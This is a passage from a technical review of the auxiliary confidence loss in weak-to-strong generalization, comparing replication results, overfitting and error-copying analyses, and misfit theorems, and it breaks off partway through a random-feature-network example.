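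Cui and colleagues also tried slot filling, in which a model reads a request to a home assistant and writes out details such as the name of a restaurant. The student, Llama-2-7B, had to generate text, so the loss applied to each token. The loss lowered the mean PGR for four of the five supervisors, but these figures are very noisy because the supervisors scored only 0.07 to 0.10 below the ceiling model. The loss appeared to help only with the supervisor whose plain-imitation runs varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.7. It is fair to conclude that the loss brought no reliable benefit on this task, but the evidence that it did harm is weaker.

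Their own method combines several supervisors and replaces both cross-entropies with a loss for a student that predicts a distribution over label probabilities. With all five supervisors, adding the student's own predictions to this loss raised the PGR from 0.63 to 0.83 on SciQ. On slot filling, the PGR rose from 0.63 to 0.67, well within the variation between seeds. When the researchers instead combined the supervisors' ordinary cross-entropies, adding the confidence term raised the PGR from 0.64 to 0.75 on SciQ but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.33 on slot filling. So whether the added term appears useful can depend on how a study implements the rest of the objective.

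Among the independent tests of the loss, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has the widest gap between supervisor and student. It used GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B to supervise Qwen-14B on SciQ and on two reading-comprehension datasets, BoolQ and CosmosQA. The experiments built on OpenAI's released code, and the paper reports that α was usually 0.5. The loss raised PGR in four of the six supervisor-dataset pairs and made almost no difference in a fifth. In the sixth, BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, it lowered PGR from 0.04 to −0.11, leaving the student at 62.2% accuracy, below its supervisor's 64.9%.

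The loss raised PGR by an average of about 0.02 with GPT-2 as supervisor and about 0.10 with Qwen-1.8B, even though the gap between supervisor and student was wider with GPT-2. This suggests that a wide gap is not enough for the loss to work, but three datasets are too few to establish a trend, and the failure on BoolQ accounts for most of the difference. GPT-2's labels for BoolQ were 65% accurate, and a student trained only to imitate them did barely better. The loss may have failed there because early training left the student with poor answers, which the confidence term then reinforced. On SciQ, the loss added about 0.15 to PGR with either supervisor, consistent with the results of Cui and colleagues.

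The same experiments tested the product loss, the alternative based on multiplying the two models' probabilities. It had done much worse than the main loss in early trials by Burns and colleagues. Here the two losses were within 0.05 of each other in five of the six cases, and the product loss was better by 0.15 in the sixth, CosmosQA with Qwen-1.8B as supervisor. The paper's own method beat both in all six cases. It trains the student on its own answer when a classifier predicts that this answer is correct, and otherwise on a weak label adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The comparison is not entirely even, because the classifier was trained on correct answers to a separate set of science questions, which the confidence loss did not use.

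In *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025) also used the loss to train a seven-billion-parameter model to judge which of two videos looks better. The labels came from five existing quality-scoring models and from artificially damaged videos whose degree of damage was known. The researchers replaced the fixed weight α with an adaptive weight, λ. On videos similar to the training material, the confidence term barely changed the rank correlation between the student's scores and human ratings, which went from 0.858 to 0.857. They report clear gains on kinds of video that differed from the training material, and attribute these to the student relying less on noisy labels. The supervisors were among the best models available for the task, so the study tests the loss in a practical system, not across a wide gap between supervisor and student.

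In the table, scores are PGR unless the row says otherwise, and each range covers five supervisors.

| Study | Supervisor → student | α | Task | Plain imitation | With the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Smallest supervisor → largest student, GPT-4 family | Up to 0.75 | 22 language datasets, median | About 0.25 | Nearly 0.8 |
| EleutherAI | Qwen1.5 0.5B → Llama 3 8B | 0.5 | 21 language datasets | Baseline | Better on 16 of 21 |
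| Cui and colleagues | Five models of 0.8–1.4B → Qwen-7B | Rises from 0 to a set maximum | SciQ | 0.42 to 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.71 |
| Cui and colleagues | The same five → Llama-2-7B | Rises from 0 to a set maximum | Slot filling | −0.07 to 0.40 | −0.25 to 0.37 |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | GPT-2 → Qwen-14B | Usually 0.5 | SciQ / BoolQ / CosmosQA | 0.46 / 0.04 / 0.21 | 0.61 / −0.11 / 0.27 |
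| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-14B | Usually 0.5 | SciQ / BoolQ / CosmosQA | 0.45 / 0.18 / 0.21 | 0.59 / 0.33 / 0.21 |
| Cao and colleagues | Five video-quality models and simulated damage → LLaVA-OneVision-Chat-7B | Adaptive λ | Familiar kinds of video, rank correlation | 0.858 | 0.857 |

None of these independent studies reproduced the rise from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, and none tried to under comparable conditions. Even if the GPT-2 model that supervised Qwen-14B was the smallest version, with about 0.12 billion parameters, the square rule puts that gap at only roughly four orders of magnitude. The students had at most 14 billion parameters, and none of the language studies reports using the α of 0.75 that Burns and colleagues used for their largest models. The evidence for the large effect therefore still comes from one team's experiments with OpenAI's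 own models.

More recent work on weak-to-strong training hasn't settled how much the loss helps. Wen and colleagues, whose AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with four billion. Human researchers tuned four earlier methods for comparison, but the auxiliary confidence loss was not among them. One of the four, training on confident weak labels, sounds similar, but it selects examples by the supervisor's confidence and does not reinforce the student's.

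## What does the loss change in the student?

Burns and colleagues found that, on the language tasks, a student trained with the confidence loss copies fewer of its supervisor's errors and loses less accuracy late in training. They added the term to let the student disagree confidently with its supervisor, and they take both results as support for that reasoning. But the term also makes the student more confident in general, and the batch cut-off uses the fact that half of the answers are "yes". Either might help for reasons that have little to do with what the student knows.

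### Accuracy over the course of training

Overfitting usually means a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. In weak-to-strong training, a student can overfit before it has seen any example twice, because it learns the kinds of mistakes its supervisor tends to make and repeats them on new questions. Burns and colleagues found that the student's accuracy usually rose throughout training when supervisor and student were close in size. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data.

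To see how much this matters, they compared students at the last training step, the step with the highest accuracy on held-out weak labels, and the step with the highest accuracy against the correct answers. They call stopping at the third "cheating" because choosing it requires the correct answers. Across all the language tasks and model pairs, PGR at this best step was about 15 points higher than at the last step and about 10 points higher than at the step chosen with weak labels. In reward modelling, the best step was typically about 5 points better than the last.

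For large gaps alone, stopping at the best step instead of the one chosen with weak labels added about 15 points under plain imitation but only about 5 with the confidence loss. Some of each gain may be noise, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

These figures suggest that most of the confidence loss's advantage does not come from preventing the late decline. If every run stopped at its best step, plain imitation would gain 15 points and the confidence loss 5, so the confidence loss's lead would shrink by 10. At the largest gap, that would reduce the lead from about 55 points to about 45. This estimate is rough because the 15 and the 5 cover a range of large gaps, while the 55 comes from one pair of models.

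Other researchers have seen the same overfitting with other models. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports it for three series of language models trained on mathematics. It also reports that discarding the wrongly labelled questions can lower the quality of the remaining set, so that the student does badly on hard questions. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), which presents one of the theories built on early stopping, reports experiments in which the student's accuracy often ends up at or below the supervisor's.

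### Agreement with the supervisor

Agreement is the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Under plain imitation, it was high on all tasks and at all model sizes, and often well above the supervisor's accuracy. A student that answered every question correctly would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Any higher agreement means the two models make some of the same errors.

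On the language tasks, the confidence loss considerably lowered the student's agreement with its supervisor, mostly on questions the supervisor got wrong. A student can become more accurate by repeating fewer of the supervisor's errors or by making fewer errors of its own where the supervisor was right, and most of the gain came from repeating fewer of the supervisor's errors. Disagreeing with a wrong yes/no answer means giving the right one, so lower agreement on these questions is part of the gain in accuracy and can't be used as independent evidence of what caused it.

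In a few of the settings where the loss worked best, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. Burns and colleagues describe such a student as fitting the true concept better than the labels it trained on. Some algebra makes this more concrete. Let a be the supervisor's accuracy and e the share of the supervisor's errors that the student repeats. Where the supervisor is right, the student is correct exactly when it agrees, so those questions add equally to accuracy and agreement. Where the supervisor is wrong, the student agrees on a share e and is correct on the rest. Therefore

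student accuracy − agreement = (1 − a)(1 − 2e)

Agreement is below accuracy only if e is less than one half, so the student corrects more than half of its supervisor's errors. In the other settings, the student repeated at least half of them, even with the confidence loss. Not all of these repeated errors need be copied, since some questions are hard enough to mislead both models. A better measure of copying would subtract the share of the supervisor's errors that the ceiling model also makes.

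Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even when trained only to imitate its labels. Burns and colleagues found this surprising because larger students have more capacity to fit the labels and these runs did not use early stopping. The trend also held when they measured agreement by cross-entropy instead of by matching answers, and overall agreement fell with student size in chess and reward modelling. They suggest that pretrained models may struggle to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. But a larger student is also more likely to have learned the right answer, and on a yes/no question both explanations predict the same result.

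The students that copy the supervisor's errors least also overfit most, probably because a large student corrects more of those errors early in training, so its correction rate can fall further. For example, a large student that corrected 60% of the errors early in training and only 40% by the end would have overfitted badly, but it would still copy less than a small student that never corrected more than 20%.

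### Changing the errors in the labels

If the loss works by stopping the student from copying errors, its effect should depend on how easy the errors are to copy. Burns and colleagues tested this by starting with correct labels and flipping enough of them to match the accuracy of a real weak model. They made several sets of labels, flipping them at random, on the longest examples, on the shortest examples, where the ceiling model was least confident, or where it was most confidently correct. PGR varied widely between sets, although all had the same number of errors.

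With randomly flipped labels, students often kept improving throughout training, but easily recognized errors, such as those on the longest examples, led to early overfitting. With labels from a real weak model, students overfit later, and the confidence loss reduced the overfitting.

A related experiment with linear classifiers combined systematic and random errors by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that the student could reproduce exactly. The student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy. It averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, which a method like the confidence loss would have to deal with.

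The hardest test added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, phrased as an opinion such as "I think this is correct". Plain imitation recovered almost none of the performance gap, with an average PGR of 0.002 ± 0.003. With the confidence loss, the average was 0.046 ± 0.108, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. The confidence loss still helped noticeably on several tasks, but its average is hard to distinguish from zero given the spread.

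The warm-up may explain this failure. In the first steps α is close to zero, so the student trains almost entirely on the weak labels, and the added sentence gives it a very simple rule that fits them. By the time α is large enough to preserve the student's answers, those answers may already match the supervisor's, and the confidence term would then reinforce the copying. Burns and colleagues did not test this explanation. A pretrained model may also tend to give answers that match an opinion stated in its prompt, in which case the sentence changed the student's initial answers as well as making the labels easier to copy.

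### Alternatives to the loss

Burns and colleagues tried many other ways to reduce copying. They describe these trials as preliminary and say some of the methods might work with better tuning, so a method's failure in these trials is only weak evidence against it.

| Method | What it does | Result in early trials |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized cross-entropy | Makes training less sensitive to wrong labels | No improvement |
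| Extra random noise in the weak labels | Makes the labels harder to predict | Less copying, especially early on, but no gain in accuracy |
| Stronger weight decay, dropout | Limits how closely the student fits its data | No significant improvement |
| LoRA | Restricts fine-tuning to small, low-rank updates | No improvement at any rank tried |
| Linear classifier first, then the whole model | Protects pretrained features from early damage | No improvement |
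| Consistency across rephrasings | Penalizes different answers to reworded questions | No improvement on a selection of datasets |
| Training only on the supervisor's most confident labels | Keeps the top 5% to 20% of each class | Helped with labels around 60% accurate, not at 70% to 80% |

The result with extra noise is perhaps the most useful of these. The noise made the student worse at reproducing the weak labels, as the confidence loss does, but did not make it more accurate. Random noise interferes with learning both correct and wrong labels, whereas the confidence loss reduces agreement mainly on the wrong ones. General limits on fitting, such as dropout, also interfere with both. Burns and colleagues suggest that these limits failed partly because the large students were already bad at imitating weak labels. Regularization might do more for a student that imitates them easily.

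The other objectives that refer to the student's own predictions also performed worse than the main loss. These were the penalties for undecided predictions and the target based on the product of the two models' probabilities. Using the geometric mean instead of the product did not help.

A calculation on a single isolated example, which is not in the paper, suggests what these alternatives lack. With α = 0.5 and a fixed cut-off of 0.5, the main loss lets a student keep its answer against any weak label strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose an entropy penalty replaces the hardened term at the same weight. For a student that answers "yes", the slope with respect to its logit z is then

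0.5(p − w) − 0.5 · z · p(1 − p)

For the student to hold its position, the second part must be at least as large as the first. At α = 0.5, this requires the weak label w to be at least p − z · p(1 − p), which is above 0.5 whenever p is. If the weak label favours "no", the penalty is therefore always too weak, and the student ends up agreeing with its supervisor. At α = 0.75, the student can hold its position if it starts with enough confidence. For example, against a weak label of 0.3, a student at 0.8 would rise to about 0.9.

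Neither the product target nor the geometric mean allows lasting disagreement on an isolated example. The geometric mean is the weaker of the two because its target is halfway between the student's and supervisor's logits, so the student stops moving only when it has copied the weak label exactly. The loss that did best in the 2023 trials is the one that most readily allows lasting disagreement. That fits the reason Burns and colleagues gave for it, but the trials were preliminary and not fully tuned, so they are weak evidence for any ranking of the methods.

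### Three possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that the loss reduces overfitting. Preventing the fall in accuracy late in training accounts for perhaps 10 points of the gain at large gaps between supervisor and student. If overfitting also includes learning the supervisor's errors at any earlier stage, reducing it accounts for much more of the gain, but this explanation mostly restates the result. It doesn't explain how the loss keeps the student from learning the errors without also keeping it from learning the task.

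The batch cut-off offers a second explanation, because it gives the student the correct proportion of "yes" answers, which the weak labels may get wrong. Suppose a supervisor answers "yes" to 70% of the questions in a balanced dataset. At least 20 of every 100 answers are then a wrong "yes". A student that has to call half of each batch "no" could correct some of these without any extra knowledge of the questions, by requiring more evidence for a "yes".

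Class balancing may well contribute on some datasets, since Burns and colleagues found that it helped significantly in a few settings, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. In most settings it made little difference, and the version of the loss that Cui and colleagues used has no batch cut-off but still raised PGR on science questions. Burns and colleagues also released code that estimates the share of "yes" answers from the weak labels, so it adds no outside knowledge of the balance, and they say it gives qualitatively similar results at large gaps. This is a loose check, because a supervisor trained on balanced data will often have an average close to one half anyway. In the test with the supervisor's answer in the prompt, most of the benefit disappeared even though the class balance was unchanged.

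Comparing accuracy with ROC AUC could help show what the loss changes in the student. If the cut-off only shifts all of a student's predictions up or down, accuracy can improve but ROC AUC can't. EleutherAI used AUC and found a small, uncertain benefit, while the large benefit reported in 2023 was in accuracy. The models also differed greatly in size, so these results can't show how much the metric matters. Reporting both metrics for the same students would show that.

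The third explanation, which Burns and colleagues had in mind, is that the loss makes the student rely more on what it learned in pretraining. EleutherAI gives a Bayesian version of this idea for weak-to-strong training in general. The supervisor's rule fits all the labels, so they are better evidence for it than for the correct rule. But pretraining has given the correct rule a much higher prior probability, which can outweigh the evidence from the labels. On this view, the confidence term gives the student's prior more weight.

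There is good evidence that the student has unused knowledge. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct answers to train linear classifiers on the student's final internal features. The classifiers averaged 72% accuracy before any fine-tuning and 78% after the student was fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for a student fine-tuned on correct answers. They were also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the student's features, even though the student didn't always give them. This experiment did not involve the confidence loss, so it shows only that the student had unused knowledge for the loss to recover.

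Results with other methods suggest that a student's ability to correct its supervisor depends on such knowledge. In simulations, *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) varied how well pretraining had prepared the student. Only a well-prepared student outperformed its supervisor. It did so early in training but lost the advantage if training went on too long, so preventing overfitting can only preserve a gain that pretraining made possible. Wen and colleagues tested a method that relies heavily on the answers a student gives before any training on the task. The method worked for chat preferences and for checking mathematics but failed for checking code, where those initial answers are much weaker.

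The explanation still has to specify more precisely what the student gains from pretraining. Methods that keep a student close to its pretrained state, such as LoRA, did not help in the early trials. The confidence loss also worked in early experiments that froze the student and trained only a new linear classifier on its features. A new classifier has no answers from pretraining for the loss to preserve. In that case, pretraining supplies features that represent some questions similarly, so the correct labels in a group of similar questions can outweigh the wrong ones.

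The hardened prediction h comes from the current student, so the loss reinforces what the student has learned since pretraining, including anything copied from its supervisor, as well as what it knew before. Taking h from a frozen copy of the large model, prompted with a few examples, would be one test of the third explanation. If the benefit comes from answers learned in pretraining, this version should work about as well as the original loss. It should work much better than the original when the supervisor's answer is included in the student's prompt but not in the frozen copy's.

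## Do misfit theories cover this loss?

Students trained with the confidence loss disagree with their supervisors more than students trained only to imitate them do, and they are more accurate on most of the language tasks. Misfit theories prove that a student's gain over its supervisor is at least as large as its misfit, which is the disagreement with the weak labels that remains after training. These proofs apply to plain imitation, where misfit remains only because the student can't fit the labels any better. The confidence loss adds disagreement by changing the training target, and the guarantee doesn't hold for the changed target.

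### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved the first result of this kind in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They consider regression, in which a model predicts a number, and measure error as the squared difference averaged over inputs. The student's representation, meaning the features that the pretrained model computes for each input, is frozen. Training changes only the final layer, which turns these features into a prediction. From all the functions that this layer can produce, training picks the one with the smallest average squared distance from the weak labels.

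The proof makes two assumptions about the set of functions available to the student. The first is that the set is convex, meaning that any average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Linear final layers satisfy this. The second, called realizability, is that some setting of the final layer would give the correct value on every input. The supervisor's labels can come from any function.

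Write y for the correct value, w for the weak label, p for the trained student's prediction, and E for the average over inputs. The supervisor's error then splits into three parts:

E[(w − y)²] = E[(p − y)²] + E[(w − p)²] + 2E[(w − p)(p − y)]

The first part is the student's error and the second is the misfit. The result follows if the third part can't be negative. To see that it can't, move the student's predictions a small fraction t of the way towards the truth, from p to p + t(y − p). Because the set is convex and contains both p and y, the student can also represent these new predictions. Their distance from the weak labels is

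E[(w − p)²] − 2tE[(w − p)(y − p)] + t²E[(y − p)²]

Training has already minimized this distance, so the move can't reduce it. For very small t the last term is negligible, which means that E[(w − p)(y − p)] can't be positive. Swapping y and p in the second factor reverses the sign, so the third part of the supervisor's error can't be negative. Therefore

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

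Geometrically, training projects the weak labels onto the student's set of functions by finding the closest point in that set. The true function is also in this set, so the lines from the projection to the weak labels and to the true function meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality is then a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

If the final layer is linear and unconstrained, the student could also have moved away from the truth, so the third part is exactly zero and the gain equals the misfit. In simulations with linear final layers, Charikar and colleagues found that gain and misfit were almost equal across 100 tasks. Where the student's set also contained the truth, the geometry guarantees that the two are equal apart from sampling error, so we can learn little about real models from the match.

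The other experiments are more informative. In one, a 12-layer pretrained model learned to predict physical properties of molecules from the labels of two-layer models, and its gain roughly tracked its misfit. Realizability is unlikely to hold exactly here. A second theorem allows for finite training data and a truth slightly outside the student's set, but it adds error terms. These terms can be large. On one of the molecular datasets, subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error sometimes gave a negative number, which is impossible for a squared error.

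Realizability also determines whether misfit is good or bad. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that a two-layer network learned from an eight-layer one, the student was worse than its supervisor by about the size of the misfit. The labels were now nearly correct, so whatever the student failed to fit added to its error. The same thing happened with the original roles when they pretrained both networks on much less data, because the larger network then learned the worse representation. A large misfit is encouraging only if we have another reason to think that the student's representation suits the task.

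### Adding self-labels to a small example

The following example with two inputs, which is not in the paper, shows what changes when the student's own predictions enter the target. Suppose the student must give the same prediction on both inputs. These constant predictors form a convex set. If the weak labels are 0.9 and 0.5, the closest constant is 0.7. Each label is 0.2 away from it, so the misfit, measured as the mean squared difference, is 0.04.

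We now add self-labels with α = 0.5 and a fixed cut-off of 0.5. We don't use the half-batch rule from Burns and colleagues because it would arbitrarily harden one of two identical predictions to 0. Both predictions of 0.7 harden to 1, so the targets become 0.95 and 0.75, and the closest constant is 0.85. That also hardens to 1, so the targets stop changing.

The table gives the errors for two possible correct values. A correct value of 0.6 means the answer to questions of this kind is "yes" 60% of the time.

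| Correct values | Supervisor error | Plain imitation (0.7) | With self-labels (0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0625 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.0225 |

Plain imitation reduces the error by exactly the misfit of 0.04 in both rows. With self-labels, the student is worse than its supervisor in the first row and much better in the second. The student answers "yes" to everything in all four cases, so its accuracy stays the same and only its confidence changes.

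The student's misfit to the original weak labels rises from 0.04 to 0.0625 in both rows. The student does worse than the supervisor by 0.0125 in the first row and better by 0.1075 in the second. Misfit therefore no longer determines the gain, or even whether there is one.

This would matter to anyone using misfit to choose between models. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing, among students trained by different supervisors, the one with the smallest difference between supervisor error and misfit. This rule picked the best student on two of their three molecular datasets. On the third, it picked a student with an error of about 5.0 when another had 3.8. If we used this rule to choose α in the first row of the table, it would favour self-labels because they increase the misfit, even though they make the student worse.

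The theorem still holds if we treat the mixed target as the supervisor. Write q for that target. With squared error, the closest function to q is also the one that minimizes the weighted sum of the two separate losses, so with h fixed the result applies directly:

student error ≤ E[(q − y)²] − E[(q − p)²]

In the first row, this gives 0.0725 − 0.01 = 0.0625, which is correct. But this compares the student with the mixed target, whose error of 0.0725 is higher than the supervisor's 0.05. To show that the student outperforms its supervisor, we would also have to show that the self-labels don't move the target too far from the truth. This depends on whether the self-labels are right, and the theorem contains no assumption about that.

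An unconstrained linear final layer allows a slightly stronger statement. Projecting a mixture of two targets gives the same result as mixing their projections. With h held at its final values, the student's prediction is therefore (1 − α)p₀ + αp₁, where p₀ comes from plain imitation and p₁ from fitting only the hardened predictions. Because squared error is convex,

student error ≤ (1 − α) · E[(p₀ − y)²] + α · E[(p₁ − y)²]

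The misfit inequality limits the first term. Limiting the second requires some reason to believe that the student's own answers are mostly right.

The calculation so far holds h fixed, but in real training h changes with the student, so the final result can depend on where the student starts. If the student in the example starts out answering "no" to both inputs, the targets are 0.45 and 0.25. The student settles at 0.35, which hardens to 0 and preserves the "no". Plain imitation ends at 0.7 from any start, because a closed convex set has only one point closest to a given set of labels. A slow warm-up would probably bring this student near 0.7 before the self-labels had much weight, and it would then move up to 0.85. The projection argument can't show this, because it describes only the minimum and not the path training takes.

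Charikar and colleagues mention the auxiliary losses briefly. They expect misfit to explain part of the gain in classification too, but think extra terms in the objective may be necessary there. They cite Burns and colleagues' finding that such terms reduce agreement with the supervisor and improve performance, but they neither prove nor test the extension to classification. They note that any misfit in their own regression setting is "in the correct direction", because projection onto a convex set containing the truth can only bring the predictions closer to it. This guarantee no longer holds when the model trains on its own labels. The 2023 trials with extra label noise showed that greater disagreement with the supervisor is not enough by itself to improve performance.

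### From squared error to cross-entropy

The language experiments used cross-entropy, not squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the inequality to a large class of losses called Bregman divergences. Each one starts from a strictly convex function ψ, whose graph curves upwards, and measures how far the graph at a lies above its tangent line at b:

D(a, b) = ψ(a) − ψ(b) − ψ′(b)(a − b)

Choosing ψ(a) = a² gives the squared difference, and choosing the negative entropy gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the part of cross-entropy that training can change. The squared difference is the same in either order, but KL(a‖b) generally differs from KL(b‖a).

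The proof carries over if training minimizes KL(p‖w), with the student's prediction first. For a convex set that contains the truth, the result, averaged over inputs, is

CE(y, p) ≤ CE(y, w) − KL(p‖w)

Standard training, including plain imitation in the 2023 experiments, minimizes KL(w‖p), with the weak label first. To see why the order matters, split the supervisor's divergence from the truth as before:

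KL(y‖w) = KL(y‖p) + KL(p‖w) + (y − p)(logit p − logit w)

The slope of KL(p‖w) with respect to p is logit p − logit w, which also appears in the last term. If the student has minimized KL(p‖w), a small move towards the truth can't reduce it, so the average of the last term can't be negative. KL(w‖p) has a different slope, so minimizing KL(w‖p) doesn't guarantee this.

The two-input example shows the difference. Let the correct values be 1 and 1, so that the supervisor's average cross-entropy is 0.40. (The theorem formally requires values strictly between 0 and 1, but 0.999 would give nearly the same figures.)

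| Training loss | Student's prediction | Student's cross-entropy | Gain | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student first, KL(p‖w) | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Standard, KL(w‖p) | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Both students outperform the supervisor, but with standard training the gain is less than half the misfit, so the inequality fails. This theorem therefore does not cover even plain imitation as Burns and colleagues ran it.

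Switching to standard cross-entropy doesn't solve the problem with self-labels either. They still move the student in the example from 0.7 to 0.85. If the correct values are both 0.6, the student's KL divergence from the truth is then 0.183, higher than the supervisor's 0.166.

Classification also makes convexity harder to satisfy. A typical final layer for yes/no questions computes a linear score and converts it to a probability with an S-shaped curve. Averaging two such layers usually gives a function that no single layer can compute, so the set of functions these layers can compute isn't convex. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore give the student k final layers, or heads, and average their probabilities with weights learned in training. The inequality then holds up to an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

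Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested this with 100 heads, using the smallest GPT-2 model to supervise three larger ones on four language datasets. All the students had lower test loss than their supervisor, and larger students had higher misfit and lower loss. But the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit. Under the inequality, it should be at least as large, apart from the error term. They attribute much of this discrepancy to a failure of realizability, since even students trained on correct labels had a substantial test loss. When they used the predictions of the best such student in place of the correct answers, gain and misfit were much closer. This supports their explanation, but it also means the original inequality poorly predicts the size of the gain on these real tasks.

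The theorem is also about loss, while the confidence term's large gain is in accuracy. Lower loss often goes with higher accuracy, but Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that their theory doesn't guarantee this. A student could reduce its loss by becoming less confident in its wrong answers without correcting any of them.

### The risk of fitting weak labels too closely

A different kind of result applies to any student, however it was trained. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, limit how far apart the student's and supervisor's errors can be. With KL divergences averaged over inputs, their bound is

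|KL(y‖p) − KL(y‖w)| ≤ C · √KL(w‖p)

A student whose predictions are close to the weak labels must have an error close to the supervisor's, so it can improve a lot only by disagreeing with those labels. Yao and colleagues conclude that the training objective probably limits the gain, because it rewards the student for reducing that disagreement.

The bound doesn't depend on the training objective, so it also covers the confidence loss, provided that all the probabilities stay above some minimum γ. But under the bound, the student can be worse than its supervisor by as much as it can be better, and this margin grows as the two disagree more.

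The bound is also extremely loose. In the proof, C equals (√2/γ) log(1/γ), where γ is the smallest probability. If γ is 0.01, C is about 650, and the bound allows the errors to differ by 65 even when the average divergence is only 0.01. By comparison, a model that always answers 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.69. The confidence loss pushes predictions towards 0 and 1, so it tends to make γ smaller and the bound looser.

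The experiments give better evidence of the risk. Yao and colleagues trained models from the GPT-2 and Pythia series to predict which of two chatbot replies people would judge less harmful. Training for more epochs (passes over the data) brought the students closer to the weak labels and lowered their accuracy. The largest GPT-2 model eventually fell below the 90.95% accuracy of the smallest, which had supervised it. This agrees with the overfitting Burns and colleagues found under plain imitation and suggests why a loss that reduces imitation of the weak labels might help. Yao and colleagues did not train a student with such a loss.

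They also derive a bound on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On yes/no tasks, the student's calibration error differs from the supervisor's by at most √(1 − exp(−KL(w‖p))). With an average divergence of 0.01, the difference is at most about 0.1, so this bound is much more useful than the one on error. The confidence loss also changes calibration directly. In the two-input example, self-labels improve calibration if the answer is always "yes" and worsen it if the answer is "yes" 60% of the time, while accuracy, and therefore any PGR based on it, stays the same.

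For regression, Yao and colleagues prove a misfit inequality much like that of Mulgund and Pabbaraju. It also assumes a convex set that contains the truth and a loss that takes the student's output as its first argument. They extend the inequality to the standard argument order under an additional assumption. In simulations, the gain was close to the misfit with either order. None of these results covers a training target that depends on the student's own predictions.

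### Is a frozen representation realistic?

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of the student. When trained on correct labels, linear classifiers on the original features reached 72% accuracy, while full fine-tuning reached 82%. If a linear final layer could express the truth using those features, the two figures should be close. Limited training data might explain some of the difference, but the gap is large enough that realizability probably fails for many of these tasks when the representation is frozen.

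The representation also changes during weak-to-strong training. Fine-tuning on weak labels before training the classifiers raised their accuracy to 78%, closing 60% of that gap. The misfit theorems treat the features as given, so they can't explain this improvement.

It may be possible to apply the theorem after training instead. If a student has minimized squared error over all its layers, its last layer must also be the best one for its final features. The proof by Charikar and colleagues then applies to those features, and realizability is more plausible for them because a linear classifier does better on them. However, this argument assumes the improved features without explaining them, and it doesn't cover students like those in the 2023 language experiments, which trained with cross-entropy and stopped early.

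Freezing the representation is still a reasonable simplification for some purposes. Burns and colleagues repeated part of the language experiment by training only linear classifiers on frozen features, and found a similar pattern of weak-to-strong gains. For images, they used AlexNet, an older network with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise linear classifiers on the frozen features of two stronger networks, which had learned those features without class labels. The first student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the second reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, so their PGRs were about 0.58 and 0.42. Mulgund and Pabbaraju report a higher accuracy for the second student when they trained 100 heads with the student-first loss, though they did not separate the effect of the loss from that of the extra heads.

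Misfit theory also explains why students in the 2023 experiments barely improved on supervisors that they could reproduce exactly. If the set of functions the student can learn includes the supervisor's function, that function fits the weak labels best, so both the misfit and the gain are zero.

The confidence loss also helped in early trials with frozen features, so the main obstacle to applying misfit theory is the training target. Charikar and colleagues, Mulgund and Pabbaraju, and Yao and colleagues all leave the confidence term out of their main theorems and experiments. The term would be easy to add to their simulations, and varying α would show how quickly the gain diverges from the misfit once the student starts to learn from its own answers.

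## Do theories of representations and training dynamics cover it?

The misfit theorems compare the weak labels with the closest fit the student can reach. Other theories describe which parts of those labels the student's features can express, or which parts it learns first, so they can explain why a student able to copy every label might still correct some of them. In almost all of these theories, the student trains only on the weak labels. The objective among them most similar to the confidence loss also pulls the student towards the strong model as it was before fine-tuning.

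### Early stopping with random features

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, so only the top layer learns. The supervisor has few units, the student has many, and neither is pretrained. The student minimizes the average squared difference between its predictions and the supervisor's, with no term that uses its own predictions as targets. Because the analysis gives the student unlimited labelled examples, the student keeps its advantage over the supervisor only if training stops early.

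Early stopping can help because gradient descent on a linear layer learns some patterns in the labels faster than others. A student that starts from zero has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−kt) of a pattern by time t, where k is the rate for that pattern.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this corrects errors. Let the correct score y be +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The supervisor is right on 80% of questions, where its score is 0.75y, and wrong on the rest, where its score is −0.5y. These scores are the sum of two uncorrelated patterns. One is 0.5y everywhere. The other is an error pattern that adds 0.25y where the supervisor is right and subtracts y where it is wrong. If the student learns the true pattern at speed 1 and the error pattern at speed 0.1, its score on the questions the supervisor gets wrong is

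y · [0.5(1 − e^(−t)) − (1 − e^(−0.1t))]

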